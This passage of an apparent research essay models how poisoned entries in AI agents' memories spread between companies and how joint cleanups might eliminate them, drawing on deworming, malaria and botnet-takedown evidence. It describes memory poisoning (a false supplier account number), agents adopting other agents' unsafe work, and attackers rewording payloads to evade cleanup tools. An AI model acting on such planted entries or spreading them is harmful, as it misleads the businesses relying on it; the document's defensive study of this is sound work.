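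But an available cure may not be in use. In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani analyzed records of 814 computer viruses from 1996 to 2000. Most strains disappeared within two months. The rest had characteristic lifetimes of six to fourteen months, depending on the type, although antivirus software usually came out within days or weeks of the first report. They conclude that persistence depended more on how people deployed protection than on how soon a remedy existed. The data can't distinguish users who installed protection late from those who never installed it, and the two groups call for different responses.

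### What a reservoir changes

So far an infection that the operators eliminate stays eliminated. Now add a reservoir that infects $c$ operators per day from outside, such as an attacker who keeps sending poisoned reports or an old document that nobody has deleted. After a perfect synchronized round, the expected number infected $t$ days later is

$$\frac{c}{b}\left(e^{bt}-1\right).$$

With $c = 0.1$ and $b = 0.1$, a group of a thousand operators goes from none to a hundred infected in about 46 days. Halving the reservoir delays this by only a week. No schedule ends the infection for good, and a joint round only postpones the need for another.

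If operators clean every 14 days with $q = 0.9$, an average of 2.3 of them are infected at any time under a synchronized schedule and 5.9 under a staggered one. This advantage depends on operators infecting each other. If $b$ is zero and every infection comes from outside, both schedules leave the same average number infected, $cT(1/q - 1/2)$. Synchronizing cleanup would therefore not help against the memory-writing buttons that Microsoft found, which are not known to spread between assistants.

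Operators that never clean can keep reinfecting the rest of the group. The model gives every cleanup an independent chance of failing, so an operator that stays infected one month will probably be clean the next. If the same 10% of operators skip every round and the other 90% clean perfectly, the average success rate is also 0.9, but an infected operator among the 10% stays infected and can infect the others indefinitely. *Measuring and modelling the effects of systematic non-adherence to mass drug administration* simulated both patterns for an infectious disease. After five years, prevalence could be up to 180 times higher when the same people missed treatment each time than when people missed it at random. A backup or task file that one operator overlooks in every cleanup can sustain an infection in the same way.

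Independent businesses face this problem in Scottish salmon farming. Farms belong to management areas, and each farm leaves its site empty, or fallow, for a time after each harvest. *The effectiveness of fallowing strategies in disease control in salmon aquaculture* (Werkman, Green and colleagues, 2011) modeled disease that spreads between neighboring farms and over longer distances, for example through shipments of live fish. When a contact had a 10% chance per month of transmitting the disease, synchronized fallowing within each area eradicated it even with 1.5 long-distance contacts per farm per month. Partly synchronized fallowing worked only up to 0.75 contacts, and unsynchronized fallowing only up to 0.15. At a 25% chance of transmission, synchronized fallowing also worked only up to 0.15.

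Companies that share files mainly with each other could form something like a management area. Outside companies would not need to join, but the group would need to keep infected files from outside fairly rare. The faster an infection spreads, the less outside contact the group could allow.

### Uneven contact

The model's least realistic assumption is that agents mix evenly. A wholesaler exchanges documents with hundreds of companies, while a small repair shop exchanges them with perhaps five. In the simulations of shared documents, a fifth of the infected agents caused most of the transmissions.

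Liu and colleagues' result covers this case. Let $\beta$ be the daily rate of infection along one link between two operators, and let $\lambda_1$ be the largest eigenvalue of the table that records who has links to whom. If everyone has the same number of links, $\lambda_1$ is that number. If a few have far more than the rest, it is larger than the average. The synchronized threshold becomes

$$\beta T < \frac{1}{\lambda_1}\ln\frac{1}{1-q},$$

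so $\beta\lambda_1$ takes the place of $b$. The threshold for random timing shrinks by the same factor. Uneven contact therefore shortens every workable interval without changing how those two strategies compare.

The effect can be large. If the wholesaler trades files with 100 customers, none of which deal with each other, the average company has about two links, but $\lambda_1$ is $\sqrt{100} = 10$. With $\beta = 0.05$, the average company infects 0.1 others per day, as in the table, yet the infection grows as if $b$ were 0.5. At $q = 0.9$, the longest synchronized interval falls from 23 days to 4.6, and the longest staggered interval falls from 16.4 days to 3.3.

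The same structure also makes the problem easier to fix, because every chain of infection between two customers runs through the wholesaler. If the wholesaler alone cleans daily, the staggered condition lets its customers clean every ten or eleven days instead of every three. This helps the hundred customers more than synchronizing would, and the wholesaler can do it without anyone's agreement. Real trading networks are less regular than this star, so the gain would be smaller, but operators with unusually many contacts still look like the place to start.

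Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani studied an extreme case, a network so unevenly connected that $\lambda_1$ grows without limit as the network gets bigger. If nodes recover at random times, an infection in a large enough network of this kind persists however slowly it spreads. It can persist at an extremely low level, which they thought might explain why so many computer viruses of the 1990s survived on a tiny fraction of machines. A network of forty companies, or even four thousand, has a finite $\lambda_1$ and therefore a threshold.

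### Estimating b and q for real fleets

No one appears to have published either number for real fleets. Of the two, $q$ is easier to measure. Operators could test their agents and stores immediately before and after a cleanup, keeping the agents disconnected so that the infection can't return before the second test. If 20% of operators test positive before and 2% after, $q$ is 0.9.

The test has to cover the whole operator, because one surviving copy counts as a failure. With ten places to clean and an independent 97% chance of success at each, $q$ is about 0.74. The test should also use a different method from the cleanup, because a search that missed a paraphrased entry while deleting will miss it again while checking, making the estimate of $q$ too high.

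To estimate $b$, operators would test again later. If 2% are infected just after the round and 8% two weeks on, then

$$b = \frac{\ln(8/2)}{14} \approx 0.1$$

per day, provided there is no reservoir. A test that always misses the same share of infections does no harm here because the error cancels out in the ratio. A reservoir does do harm, since infections arriving from outside look like spread between operators. Over a short period the two can be hard to tell apart from counts alone. Provenance records would help, because they show which document an entry came from and who sent it.

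In *A rationale for continuing mass antibiotic distributions for trachoma*, Ray, Porco and colleagues (2007) used infection rates among children in 16 Ethiopian villages, measured before a mass treatment and two and six months after it, to estimate how fast the infection spread and how fast people recovered. They took the share cured per round as known, then compared their model's predictions with data from the following year and a half. Repeated rounds could eliminate the infection from a village, but they note that even occasional reintroduction from elsewhere would prevent that from lasting.

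Researchers can measure some things in agents that they can't measure in villages. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) break the spread of unsafe behavior into three factors: how often an affected agent passes something on, how likely the recipient is to adopt it, and how long the agent stays affected. Their experiments mainly address the second factor. Recipients carried out a harmful action in 40% to 95% of cases after receiving another agent's unsafe work in progress, compared with 0% to 5% on normal tasks. The researchers write that contact rates and recovery times "require instrumented cluster experiments", meaning experiments on groups of connected agents with full logging.

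Companies could count contacts by using their existing email and file logs to see how many outside documents their agents read and from whom. Multiplying that count by an adoption rate from the laboratory would give a first guess at $b$. This estimate would probably be too high, because laboratory attacks are usually tuned to the model they are tested on and most documents from an infected company would not carry the infection.

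One trial with forty companies would not settle much either. In one of the Ethiopian villages, half the children were infected at the start, and none tested positive at any of the five visits after the first treatment. In similar villages, the infection came back. Ray and colleagues' simulations show the same variation between identical villages, so an infection that disappears after one joint cleanup may have done so by chance.

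## What did mass treatment for intestinal worms show about reinfection?

Health programs in many poor countries treat large groups of people for intestinal worms every six or twelve months, and the worms usually come back. The programs treat many people at about the same time but leave their surroundings mostly unchanged. A joint cleanup of agents would have the same problem if it cleared every agent's memory but missed the old emails and shared documents.

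The worms are roundworm, whipworm and hookworm, which biologists call soil-transmitted helminths. Adult worms live in the gut, where females lay eggs that leave the body in feces. Where people have no toilets, the eggs end up in the soil. People swallow roundworm and whipworm eggs with contaminated food. Hookworm eggs hatch in warm, moist soil, and the larvae enter through the skin, usually on the feet, and travel to the small intestine.

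A single dose of albendazole, the usual drug, kills about 94% of adult hookworms. It does not affect the eggs and larvae in the soil, and people do not develop strong immunity to the worms. A treated person can therefore be reinfected the next day by walking barefoot on contaminated soil.

Mass drug administration (MDA) means treating everyone eligible in a population in the same round, without testing each person first. Coverage is the share of eligible people that a round reaches.

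### How quickly the worms came back

*Soil-Transmitted Helminth Reinfection after Drug Treatment* (Jia, Melville and colleagues, 2012) pooled studies that measured infection before and after treatment. The table shows the share of people infected afterward as a percentage of the share infected before.

| Worm | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 26% | 68% | 94% |
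| Whipworm | 36% | 67% | 82% |
| Hookworm | 30% | 55% | 57% |

A year after treatment, roundworm was almost as common as before, while hookworm had returned to a little over half its earlier level. The difference is probably partly because adult hookworms live about two years and roundworms about one. Vegvari, Truscott and colleagues (2019) note in *Human population movement can impede the elimination of soil-transmitted helminth transmission* that long-lived worms take longer to return to their old numbers.

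The pooled figures are rough because results varied widely between studies, and the three-month figures for whipworm and hookworm rest on one study each. Some infections counted as reinfections were also never cured, since a later test can't distinguish failed treatment from reinfection. When Jia and colleagues left out two whipworm studies with poor cure rates, the six-month figure fell from 67% to 54%.

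Repeating the treatment did not necessarily prevent reinfection. In one study, people took a roundworm drug four times at three-month intervals. Three months after the last dose, roundworm was back to 47% of its original level.

The same people tended to catch the worms again. Those who had roundworm before treatment were almost twice as likely as others to have it six months afterward. Simmonds, Maddren and colleagues (2026), in *Predisposition to Ascaris lumbricoides reinfection in the Geshiyaro project in southern Ethiopia*, found a moderate tendency toward reinfection in the same people among 9,487 participants over seven years of surveys. They don't know why, but suspect lasting differences in people's surroundings and behavior. Agents probably differ in a similar way, since some read far more outside documents than others. An operator could record which agents were infected and check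 those first next time.

In many of the pooled studies, only children received treatment. They could have caught new worms from soil contaminated before the treatment or from soil that untreated adults contaminated afterward. The figures do not distinguish between these two sources, but treating adults too would reduce only the second.

### What happened when programs treated everyone

Ajjampur, Aruldas and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility of interrupting the transmission of soil-transmitted helminths*, report on DeWorm3, a trial of treating adults as well as children in Benin, India and Malawi. The researchers divided one area in each country into 40 clusters of at least 1,650 people, with about 358,000 people in total. Half the clusters in each country, chosen at random, got community-wide treatment, in which local distributors went door to door twice a year for three years and offered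 albendazole to nearly everyone older than one year (two years in Malawi). In the other clusters, only children got the drug, mostly at school, once a year in Benin and Malawi and twice a year in India.

All deworming then stopped for two years, after which the researchers tested about 117,000 people. They counted transmission as interrupted in a cluster if they were confident that no more than 2% of people there had the area's main worm, which was a hookworm in all three countries.

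| | Benin | India | Malawi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage per community-wide round | 82–92% | 82–95% | 79–92% |
| Hookworm before the trial, community-wide clusters | 7.2% | 28.6% | 14.5% |
| Hookworm two years after the last round, community-wide clusters | 1.8% | 9.8% | 4.1% |
| Hookworm two years after the last round, school-based clusters | 4.0% | 22.0% | 10.0% |
| Difference after statistical adjustment | 56% lower | 59% lower | 60% lower |
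| Transmission interrupted, community-wide clusters | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Transmission interrupted, school-based clusters | 6 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Community-wide treatment clearly reduced infection, and two years after the final round, hookworm was still at only a quarter to a third of its starting level in those clusters. But treatment rarely ended transmission. Even in Benin, the difference between 11 clusters and 6 could easily be due to chance. Earlier models had suggested that three years of twice-yearly treatment at high coverage could be enough to end transmission. That is a reason to be careful with the much simpler thresholds calculated above for agents.

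The researchers have not yet tested the samples they collected right after the last round, because they lacked the resources. Without those results, it is unclear whether infection in the failed clusters never fell far enough, or fell and then rose again.

In Benin, where enough clusters succeeded to allow a comparison, the successful ones started with less hookworm (3.5% on average, against 11.6% in the others). They were also more densely populated, and fewer of their homes had earthen floors (10% against 23%). These are features of towns, where people have less contact with contaminated soil, although earthen floors could also be a sign of general poverty.

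Coverage did not explain which clusters succeeded. It averaged 84% in the successful clusters and 87% in the others. But coverage was high everywhere, so the trial could not test the effect of low coverage. Comparing community-wide with school-based treatment is more informative, and in that comparison treating more of the community made a large difference.

Evidence from elsewhere in Malawi is similar, at least for roundworm. Until 2014, the country treated whole communities for lymphatic filariasis, another worm disease, partly with albendazole. Afterward it kept treating schoolchildren. *The impact of the termination of Lymphatic Filariasis mass drug administration* (Farah, Fronterrè and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a schoolchild's odds of having roundworm were 1.8 times as high after the community-wide program ended as during it. Hookworm did not increase similarly. The study compares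 two periods rather than randomized groups, and drug resistance might explain some of the increase in roundworm.

Even when coverage is high in each round, the same people can also be missed repeatedly. In the Benin clusters, around 60% of residents took the drug in every round for which they were eligible. If each person had had an independent 85% chance of being reached in each round, only about 38% would have taken it in all six. Some residents were eligible for fewer than six rounds, which explains part of the gap. The rest suggests that the misses were concentrated among the same people. That pattern lets an infection survive in a group that looks well covered. A joint cleanup should therefore track which operators have missed several rounds, as well as how many took part in the latest one.

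### Infection from untreated neighbors

DeWorm3's clusters bordered one another, so people in a treated cluster often lived near adults who had not taken the drug. The trial found no link between migration and success in Benin, but it measured migration only as the share of residents who had spent most of the past year elsewhere. It did not record where visitors came from or whether they had worms.

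Vegvari and colleagues studied such visits by simulating two villages of 500 people each. One received treatment for five years, with a random 75% of its residents taking the drug in each round, and the other received none. Every year some young adults from the untreated village spent six months in the treated one, as seasonal workers do. When 60–70% of people had worms at the start, 10 to 15 arrivals a year (2–3% of the population) could reduce the chance of elimination to below 50%.

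Where infection was less common, arrivals made little difference during the program but mattered later. With arrivals of just 2% a year, the treated village had a less than 50% chance of being free of worms 15 years after treatment stopped, even if worms had been fairly rare to begin with. If a village had already eliminated worms, a single visit by ten people from a heavily infected village was more likely than not to bring the infection back.

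The researchers recommend timing treatment to coincide with seasonal migration, treating new arrivals, and cooperating across borders. These measures are meant to reach people who would otherwise miss treatment, rather than to synchronize treatment for its own sake. The simulated program failed because the second village never received the drug, and the researchers did not test treating the two villages at different times.

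For the forty companies, the equivalent of treating new arrivals would be checking documents from outside the group as they come in. This would help whether or not the companies cleaned on the same day.

An alternative is to treat the neighbors too. Collyer, Truscott and colleagues (2023), in *How important is the spatial movement of people*, simulated this for Kwale, an area of Kenya with about 738,000 people. They divided it into squares three kilometers across and fitted their model to hookworm surveys from a real treatment trial. They then simulated a more ambitious program, with 16 rounds of treatment in every square over eight years at 85% coverage.

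When the simulated people never left their own squares, the infection disappeared and was still absent ten years later, but when they made trips, it returned across the area within ten years, largely in the places where it had been common before. Every square had been treated and had reached a very low level of infection by the end of treatment. The researchers think a few leftover infections were enough to bring it back. Any one person is unlikely to carry worms to another village and restart transmission there, but among hundreds of thousands of people, someone probably will.

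The result may be too pessimistic. The model's trip lengths came from mobile phone records in Namibia, and Kenyans may travel differently. The model also underestimated how well treatment worked in the real trial. Where only schoolchildren got the drug, it predicted that 14% of people would have hookworm after two years, and the survey found 10%. Where everyone got the drug twice a year, it predicted 7.7% and the survey found 6.7%.

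### How much of this is about timing?

None of these studies compared synchronized with staggered treatment. In DeWorm3, staff tried each household up to three times over one to two weeks, then followed up with the people they had missed within another week or two. Neighbors therefore probably took the drug within a few weeks of one another, while worms take months to return. Schoolchildren in the other clusters were also treated together. The two groups differed in who took the drug and, in Benin and Malawi, in how often.

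The comparison is cleaner in India because schools there were also supposed to treat children twice a year. Hookworm there was 59% lower with community-wide treatment, about the same difference as in the other two countries. That suggests most of the benefit came from reaching adults, although the pandemic disrupted some school rounds.

So DeWorm3 cannot show how much synchrony contributed, but it does show that synchronized rounds with high coverage are not always enough. If everyone takes the drug in the same week, people and their neighbors are cleared of worms together, but larvae already in the soil can still infect anyone who has just been treated.

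In *Community-wide deworming strategies to reduce high hookworm burden in endemic communities*, Ramesh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 45 villages in southern India to one round of treatment, two rounds a month apart, or four rounds, with the second pair about six months after the first. The second round was meant to remove worms that people had picked up from larvae in the soil just after the first round.

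Villages given two rounds of treatment did not do detectably better than villages given one at any point in the following two years. Four rounds did help. A year after the last round, 1.2% of people in those villages had hookworm, compared with 5.0% in the single-round villages, but by two years the difference was no longer statistically significant.

The researchers suggest that the extra round failed because infection kept coming from untreated people, animals and open defecation. Only seven of the 2,770 households had a working toilet. About 16% of residents were also away during the study, mostly for temporary work. A month may instead have been the wrong interval, but the result is consistent with ongoing contamination. Similarly, a second sweep of agents a month after the first would achieve little if they were still using the poisoned supplier list.

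This trial randomized the number and spacing of rounds within each village, but did not test whether neighboring villages should be treated together. The closest evidence on this is a simulation of river blindness, a disease caused by a different worm, which blackflies spread from person to person. In *The impact of mass drug administration expansion to low onchocerciasis prevalence settings*, De Vos, Stolk and colleagues (2021) modeled two villages of about 400 people each. The first had many flies. The second had too few to sustain the infection by itself, but villagers spent an average of 3% of their time in the other village. After 12 years of treatment in the first village alone, the infection came back in 30 of 100 runs, compared with one when both villages were treated.

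The researchers also varied when treatment began in the second village, this time with people spending 5% of their time away. Reaching a 90% chance of elimination took 13.5 years if only the first village got the drug, 10.7 years if both got it throughout, and 10.9 years if the second village started five years late. Starting together therefore made little difference, as long as both villages were receiving treatment in the final years.

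In all these runs the two villages stopped treatment in the same year, so the simulation does not show what happens if one stops early. The second village was also an easy case because its infection depended on the first. Still, the result is encouraging for anyone organizing a joint cleanup over several rounds, because a company that misses the early rounds may do little harm if it takes part in the last few.

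The time of year can also matter. In a simulation of roundworm in *The impact of seasonality on the dynamics and control of Ascaris lumbricoides*, eight yearly treatments could eliminate the worm locally if given near the middle of the modeled year, but not near the beginning or end. The seasons cause this difference, so it would occur even in a village with no neighbors.

Nobody appears to have run a trial that isolates the effect of synchronized treatment on intestinal worms. Such a trial would have to give every village the same drug, at the same coverage, the same number of times a year. In some districts all the villages would take it in the same month, and in others each village would have its own month. The difference in later infection between the two groups of districts would be the effect of synchrony.

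### Why worms can die out before the last one is gone

Worm programs have one advantage that an agent cleanup would lack. The worms reproduce sexually, and a female needs a male in the same person to produce fertile eggs. If each worm is equally likely to be male or female, the chance that a person with $n$ worms has at least one of each is

$$1 - 2^{\,1-n}.$$

A person with only one worm can't pass on the infection, because the worm has no mate. The chance of having both a male and a female is 50% with two worms and 94% with five. As treatment reduces the number of worms, a larger share of the survivors lack a mate, so fewer fertile eggs reach the soil and the next generation is smaller still. Below a level called the breakpoint, the worms die out without further treatment. *Prospects for elimination of soil-transmitted helminths* notes that treatment can therefore stop before every worm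 is gone.

The breakpoint is usually low because worms are concentrated in a few people, who are likely to carry both male and female worms even when worms are rare overall. *The coverage and frequency of mass drug administration* puts it at an average of less than one worm per person. Repeated treatment can also shift the breakpoint by changing how worms are distributed among people, as Collyer and Anderson (2021) discuss in *Probability distributions of helminth parasite burdens within the human host population*.

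DeWorm3's 2% threshold is an estimate of the breakpoint. In the models behind it, worms fail to recover in more than 90% of the clusters that get below the threshold. Ajjampur and colleagues say this needs more checking. The Kenyan simulation is also a reason for doubt, because worms in it came back from very low levels once people traveled.

Unlike a worm, a poisoned entry doesn't need a mate to reproduce, so one surviving copy may be enough to restart the spread. In Vegvari and colleagues' simulation, one or two visitors from an infected village posed no significant risk to a village without worms, but there is no similar reason to think one or two poisoned documents would be safe. Any single copy might fail to spread, as most infected agents did in the 30-agent simulations described earlier, but it doesn't become less likely to spread as other copies disappear.

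A closer parallel may be the threadworm *Strongyloides stercoralis*, which, unlike the other soil-transmitted worms, can complete its life cycle inside one person. Albendazole does not work well against it, but ivermectin is more suitable. *Impact of Community Treatment With Ivermectin for the Control of Scabies* reports that after communities in the Solomon Islands took ivermectin to treat scabies, the share of children with antibodies to threadworm fell from 9.3% to 5.1%. That reduction is useful, but it is only weak evidence about whether mass treatment could eliminate such a parasite.

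Unlike worms, poisoned text can also survive indefinitely, for example in an old backup. In the Kenyan model, hookworm larvae survive in soil for an average of 12 days and adult worms for about two years, so a village that stopped adding eggs to its soil would eventually be rid of them.

Other differences make reinfection easier to prevent in agents. A company can search its files, correct the supplier list and delete the original report, but nobody can search a field for every hookworm larva. The company can also try to make its agents more resistant, for instance with the kind of warning that worked against "mind viruses", whereas people gain little protection from having had worms. If measures like these keep $R$ below 1, a few leftover copies will not restart an outbreak.

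Without them, a target like DeWorm3's would be of little use. Two percent of forty companies is less than one company, so the group could meet the target only if no member were infected.

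## What did mass treatment for malaria show about repeated rounds and rebound?

Malaria campaigns, like deworming programs, treat whole communities at about the same time. But malaria drugs can also protect people for about a month afterward, and several recent trials repeated treatment monthly to extend that protection. These trials show the effects of repeated rounds while reinfection is partly blocked, and what happens once the protection ends.

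Single-celled parasites cause malaria, and mosquitoes carry them from person to person. *Plasmodium falciparum* is the deadliest species and was the main target of these trials. *Plasmodium vivax* is usually milder but can lie dormant in the liver.

### Why treat people who feel well?

Many infected people have no symptoms and too few parasites for an ordinary test to detect. McLean, Indrasuta and colleagues (2021), in *Mass drug administration for the acceleration of malaria elimination*, surveyed 43 villages in Kayin state, Myanmar, before a treatment trial there. The rapid test that health workers use in the field detected only 13% of the falciparum infections found by a sensitive laboratory test.

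Using the laboratory test on everyone isn't practical. The test costs about $40 per sample, takes days and still misses roughly 30% of infected people, according to Lek, Callery and colleagues (2020) in *Tools to accelerate falciparum malaria elimination in Cambodia*. They see little promise in testing everyone and treating only those who test positive, although villagers tend to prefer this approach.

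*Short-term Impact of Mass Drug Administration With Dihydroartemisinin Plus Piperaquine on Malaria* (Eisele, Bennett and colleagues, 2016) compared three approaches in Zambia: treating everyone, treating only households where someone tested positive, and no mass treatment. In areas where malaria was less common, 0.5% of young children tested positive after two rounds of treatment for everyone, compared with 1.2% under household treatment and 2.5% with no mass treatment. Only treatment for everyone had a statistically significant effect, and that result is based on just two infections, compared with nine in the group without mass treatment.

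### Why three rounds?

von Seidlein, Peto and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of targeted malaria elimination with mass drug administrations*, give two reasons for treating villages three times, a month apart. Some residents are away during any one round. Infected mosquitoes can also live for 30 days, so one that bit a villager just before the first round may still be infectious when the drug's protection wears off. Three rounds protect people for about three months, which is long enough for those mosquitoes to die.

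Their trial ran from 2013 to 2017 in 16 remote villages in Myanmar, Vietnam, Cambodia and Laos. The researchers first made sure every village had bed nets and access to diagnosis and treatment. They then paired similar villages that were near each other and randomly chose one of each pair for immediate treatment, while the other waited nine to twelve months.

In the villages treated first, 86% of people took part in at least one round and 57% in all three. The share carrying falciparum fell from 5.1% to 0.4% by month 3, a month after the last round, but rose to 3.3% by month 12. In the villages still waiting for treatment, the share was 7.2% at the start, 5.1% at month 3 and 6.1% at month 12. After a year, the treated villages still had about half the infection rate of the untreated villages, but most of the initial drop had reversed.

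The researchers attribute the rebound to leftover infections spreading within the villages and to malaria arriving from surrounding areas. Drug failure explains little of it, since 94% of the infected participants the researchers could follow up cleared their infections. Treating neighboring villages in the same campaign would mainly reduce the malaria arriving from outside.

Results were much better in a trial in four Cambodian villages. In *A Controlled Trial of Mass Drug Administration to Interrupt Transmission*, Tripura, Peto and colleagues (2018) counted one case of falciparum illness in the two treated villages in the year after treatment began, and 50 in the two villages still waiting for treatment. The rates were 1.5 and 37.1 cases per 1,000 person-years (one person-year is one person followed for one year), but had been similar the year before. After the waiting villages also took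 the drug, none of the four had a case for another 12 months.

This happened even though only 58% of eligible residents took all three rounds, while 88% took at least one. The two pairs of villages were also treated a year apart, so in this area neighbors did not have to act together. But four villages are a small sample, and falciparum was already uncommon there. Before treatment, surveys found it in 0.9% of residents in the first pair and 2.4% in the second.

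### Rebound in Kayin

McLean and colleagues followed their villages for longer. They compared eight treated clusters, most of them single villages, with eight untreated ones, and arranged for every cluster to have bed nets and a community health worker. The table shows the share of adults carrying falciparum.

| | Before | Month 3 | Month 10 | Month 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three rounds of treatment | 14.5% | 1.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% |
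| No mass treatment | 16.6% | 10.6% | 5.8% | 2.7% |

The treated clusters had lost their advantage by month 33, mainly because the untreated clusters caught up. Mass treatment reduced malaria sooner, but health workers and bed nets seem to have eventually reduced it by about as much. The untreated clusters may also have benefited from treated neighbors, but even the most isolated of them improved.

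One treated cluster had no active health worker until seven months after the first round. Falciparum fell there at first, then rebounded strongly, and the cluster ended up with the highest rate of falciparum illness in the treated group. One cluster is weak evidence, but it suggests that routine care needs to follow a round of treatment. The more isolated treated clusters had the least falciparum afterward.

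Many of the remaining infections were in people who had missed the treatment. At month 3, 10% of them carried falciparum, compared with 0.6% of those who had taken the drug. Some of that gap may reflect how they live, since people who had recently slept in the forest also tended to have more infections.

### Dormant infections

The drug in these trials clears vivax from the blood but leaves its dormant liver forms, which can cause a relapse months or years later. Only one class of drugs works against the liver forms, according to Schneider, Shah and colleagues (2023) in *Mass Drug Administration to Reduce Malaria Transmission*. Those drugs can destroy red blood cells in people with a particular enzyme deficiency, so health workers have to test for the deficiency first. None of the trials described here gave everyone a full course of those drugs.

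In the first two Cambodian villages, the share of people carrying vivax fell from 10.5% to 0.6% in three months but had risen to 4.7% after a year. In Kayin's treated clusters, the share fell from 23.3% to 4.5%, rose to 13.4% by month 10, and then declined gradually. Schneider and colleagues pooled five trials and found 85% less vivax in treated communities than in untreated ones after one to three months, but no difference after four to twelve months. Some of the later infections were probably new ones from mosquitoes rather than relapses.

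A poisoned entry that no request has yet retrieved is similar in some ways. If the wholesaler tested its assistant's behavior the day after a cleanup, the result could look as good as Cambodia's 0.6%, but the false account number could still come up at the next invoice. Repeating the cleanup would not help if the method can't find such entries.

The parallel is limited, because a dormant entry is ordinary text that an operator can search for and delete. It also becomes active only when a relevant request arrives, which may never happen.

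### Why two rounds failed in Zanzibar

In *A cluster randomised controlled trial of two rounds of mass drug administration*, Morris, Msellem and colleagues (2018) treated eight malaria hotspots in Zanzibar twice, four weeks apart, and compared them with eight others. The rounds reached 91% and 88% of residents. Over the next six months, the treated areas had 3.9 malaria cases per 1,000 people and the others had 4.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A survey three months after treatment also found no benefit.

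The researchers offer several explanations. Two rounds in one year may not protect people for long enough, and the coverage figures overstate how many people were protected. Each round consisted of three daily doses, and staff left at least two of them for people to take at home. The researchers estimate from interviews and blood tests that only about 73% of residents completed the course in each round. Companies in a joint cleanup could similarly overstate their coverage by reporting that they had finished without cleaning their backups.

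Travelers also brought malaria back to Zanzibar. About 26% of patients had recently been away, compared with under 1% of the general population. Travel can't be the whole explanation, because excluding travelers' cases did not reveal a benefit from mass treatment, though travelers could still have infected their neighbors through mosquitoes.

The campaign also started late, because of elections and trouble importing the drugs, and the second round fell in the peak season. Malaria declined across the island that year, probably because the rains were short. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall from 12 cases per 1,000 people to 6, but even the untreated areas had only 4.2. The trial could therefore have missed a moderate benefit.

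A third round may not have changed the result. *A non-randomized, open-label study to assess the impact of rounds of mass drug administration*, from the island of São Tomé, reports that malaria fell by 80% within a year in areas given three rounds and by 72% in areas given two. The 72% decline was not statistically significant, and without random assignment or an untreated group, it is hard to know how much of either decline the drugs caused.

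### Did mass treatment select for drug resistance?

Giving a drug to everyone could favor the parasites that survive it. McLean and colleagues looked for this in Kayin, where many falciparum parasites already had mutations linked to resistance to artemisinin, the drug family that includes one of the two drugs in the combination. In the treated clusters, 54% of the infections they could analyze had such mutations, both before treatment and just afterward. They never found the marker for resistance to piperaquine, the other drug. Because there were far fewer infections, the share of people carrying a mutant parasite fell from 4.5% to 0.9%.

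This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the second 54% is seven samples out of 13, too few to rule out a modest shift. Three of the four people who had falciparum at month 3 despite three full courses had parasites with the mutations.

The same drugs later did worse in Cambodia. Lek and colleagues cite unpublished data from 2018 in which 18 of 45 infected people still had falciparum a month after a single course. Cambodia had used this combination as its standard malaria treatment until 2016, so mass treatment was not necessarily the cause of the poorer results.

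Agent operators may face resistance sooner, because parasites become resistant through chance mutations, whereas an attacker can find out which wording a cleanup tool misses and use it deliberately. If operators run the same tool in every round, it will probably work less well over time.

### How long the benefit lasts

The review by Schneider and colleagues, which appears to be the most recent systematic one, found that mass treatment worked briefly where fewer than 10% of people had falciparum malaria. After one to three months, the share infected was 75% lower than in untreated communities. After four to twelve months, the reduction was 18%, which could have been due to chance. Where falciparum was more common, the review found no effect in either period. None of the trials tested a prolonged program.

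The World Health Organization (WHO, 2025) conditionally recommends mass treatment to reduce falciparum transmission in areas where transmission is low, but warns that the effect "wanes within 1–3 months". It limits the recommendation to places where little malaria arrives from outside and other control measures are already working. WHO (2026) published a newer edition of the guidelines in September, but none of the four updated recommendations it lists concerns mass treatment.

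An earlier expert group was more optimistic and reported that in many low-transmission areas, the effect on falciparum malaria lasted more than 30 months when other measures continued (WHO, 2019). Both statements can be true if most places resembled Kayin, where infection stayed low for years in treated villages but eventually fell to similar levels in untreated ones.

Mass treatment has helped eliminate malaria in only a few places. Schneider and colleagues name the islands of Aneityum in Vanuatu and Lanyu off Taiwan, both of which also had mosquito control.

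### What carries over to agents

Poisoned documents still in circulation can reinfect agents after a cleanup, as mosquitoes can reinfect people after mass treatment. A second round of cleanup would catch agents reinfected since the first. But the documents don't disappear within weeks as mosquitoes do, so someone still has to find and correct them.

Temporary protection may be the most useful idea to borrow. In Kayin, staff took up to two weeks to reach all eight clusters in each round, well within the month that the drug protects people. A cleaned agent has no such protection by default, but its operator could stop it from saving anything from outside documents for a month. Although the agent would lose some useful notes, companies that had not yet cleaned up could not reinfect it, so exact timing would matter much less. In the model described earlier, more than half of operators were infected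 again by the end of a thirty-day cleanup window. None would be if every cleanup worked and fully protected the operator for those thirty days.

As in Benin's deworming program, the same people in the Cambodian villages tended to miss each round. About 12% of eligible residents missed all three rounds, whereas only 2% would have if people had missed rounds at random with the same average coverage. In a joint cleanup by forty companies, those rates would mean about five companies never clean up, rather than about one. WHO advises programs to use later rounds to look for people missed earlier, and the organizers of a joint cleanup could likewise start each later round by contacting the companies that missed previous ones.

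Health workers in the trials also tried to keep new arrivals from bringing malaria back. In Kayin, they offered a course of the drug to everyone who moved into a treated village during the following year, and 120 of 149 newcomers took it. A company could likewise check a new agent's memory and files before connecting it to shared documents. WHO suggests scheduling rounds for times when few people are traveling. For the forty companies, that might be a holiday week, when they share few documents.

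## What did the Conficker and Emotet operations achieve?

Computer security teams have tried before to clear infections from machines that belong to many different owners. A botnet is a group of computers that malicious software, or malware, has placed under an attacker's remote control, usually without the owners' knowledge. In the simplest design, every infected computer regularly contacts a control server and follows the server's instructions, such as to send spam. Defenders have to both cut the computers off from the attacker and remove the malware from each one.

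For the first job, defenders often use a sinkhole, a server they run that receives traffic intended for the infected machines' controller. The malware stays on the machines, which keep connecting but receive no commands, and the defenders can log the address of each machine that connects.

### Srizbi's fallback

The Srizbi botnet sent perhaps 40% of the world's spam in 2008. On November 11 of that year, internet providers disconnected McColo, the company that hosted Srizbi's control servers (Mori, Esquivel and colleagues, 2009, *Understanding the World's Worst Spamming Botnet*). But each of the roughly 500,000 infected computers carried a formula for generating random-looking domain names, the names used in web addresses. If the usual server stopped answering, the computer tried these names one by one until something replied. The attackers had the same formula, so to regain control they only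 had to register one of the names and put a new server behind it.

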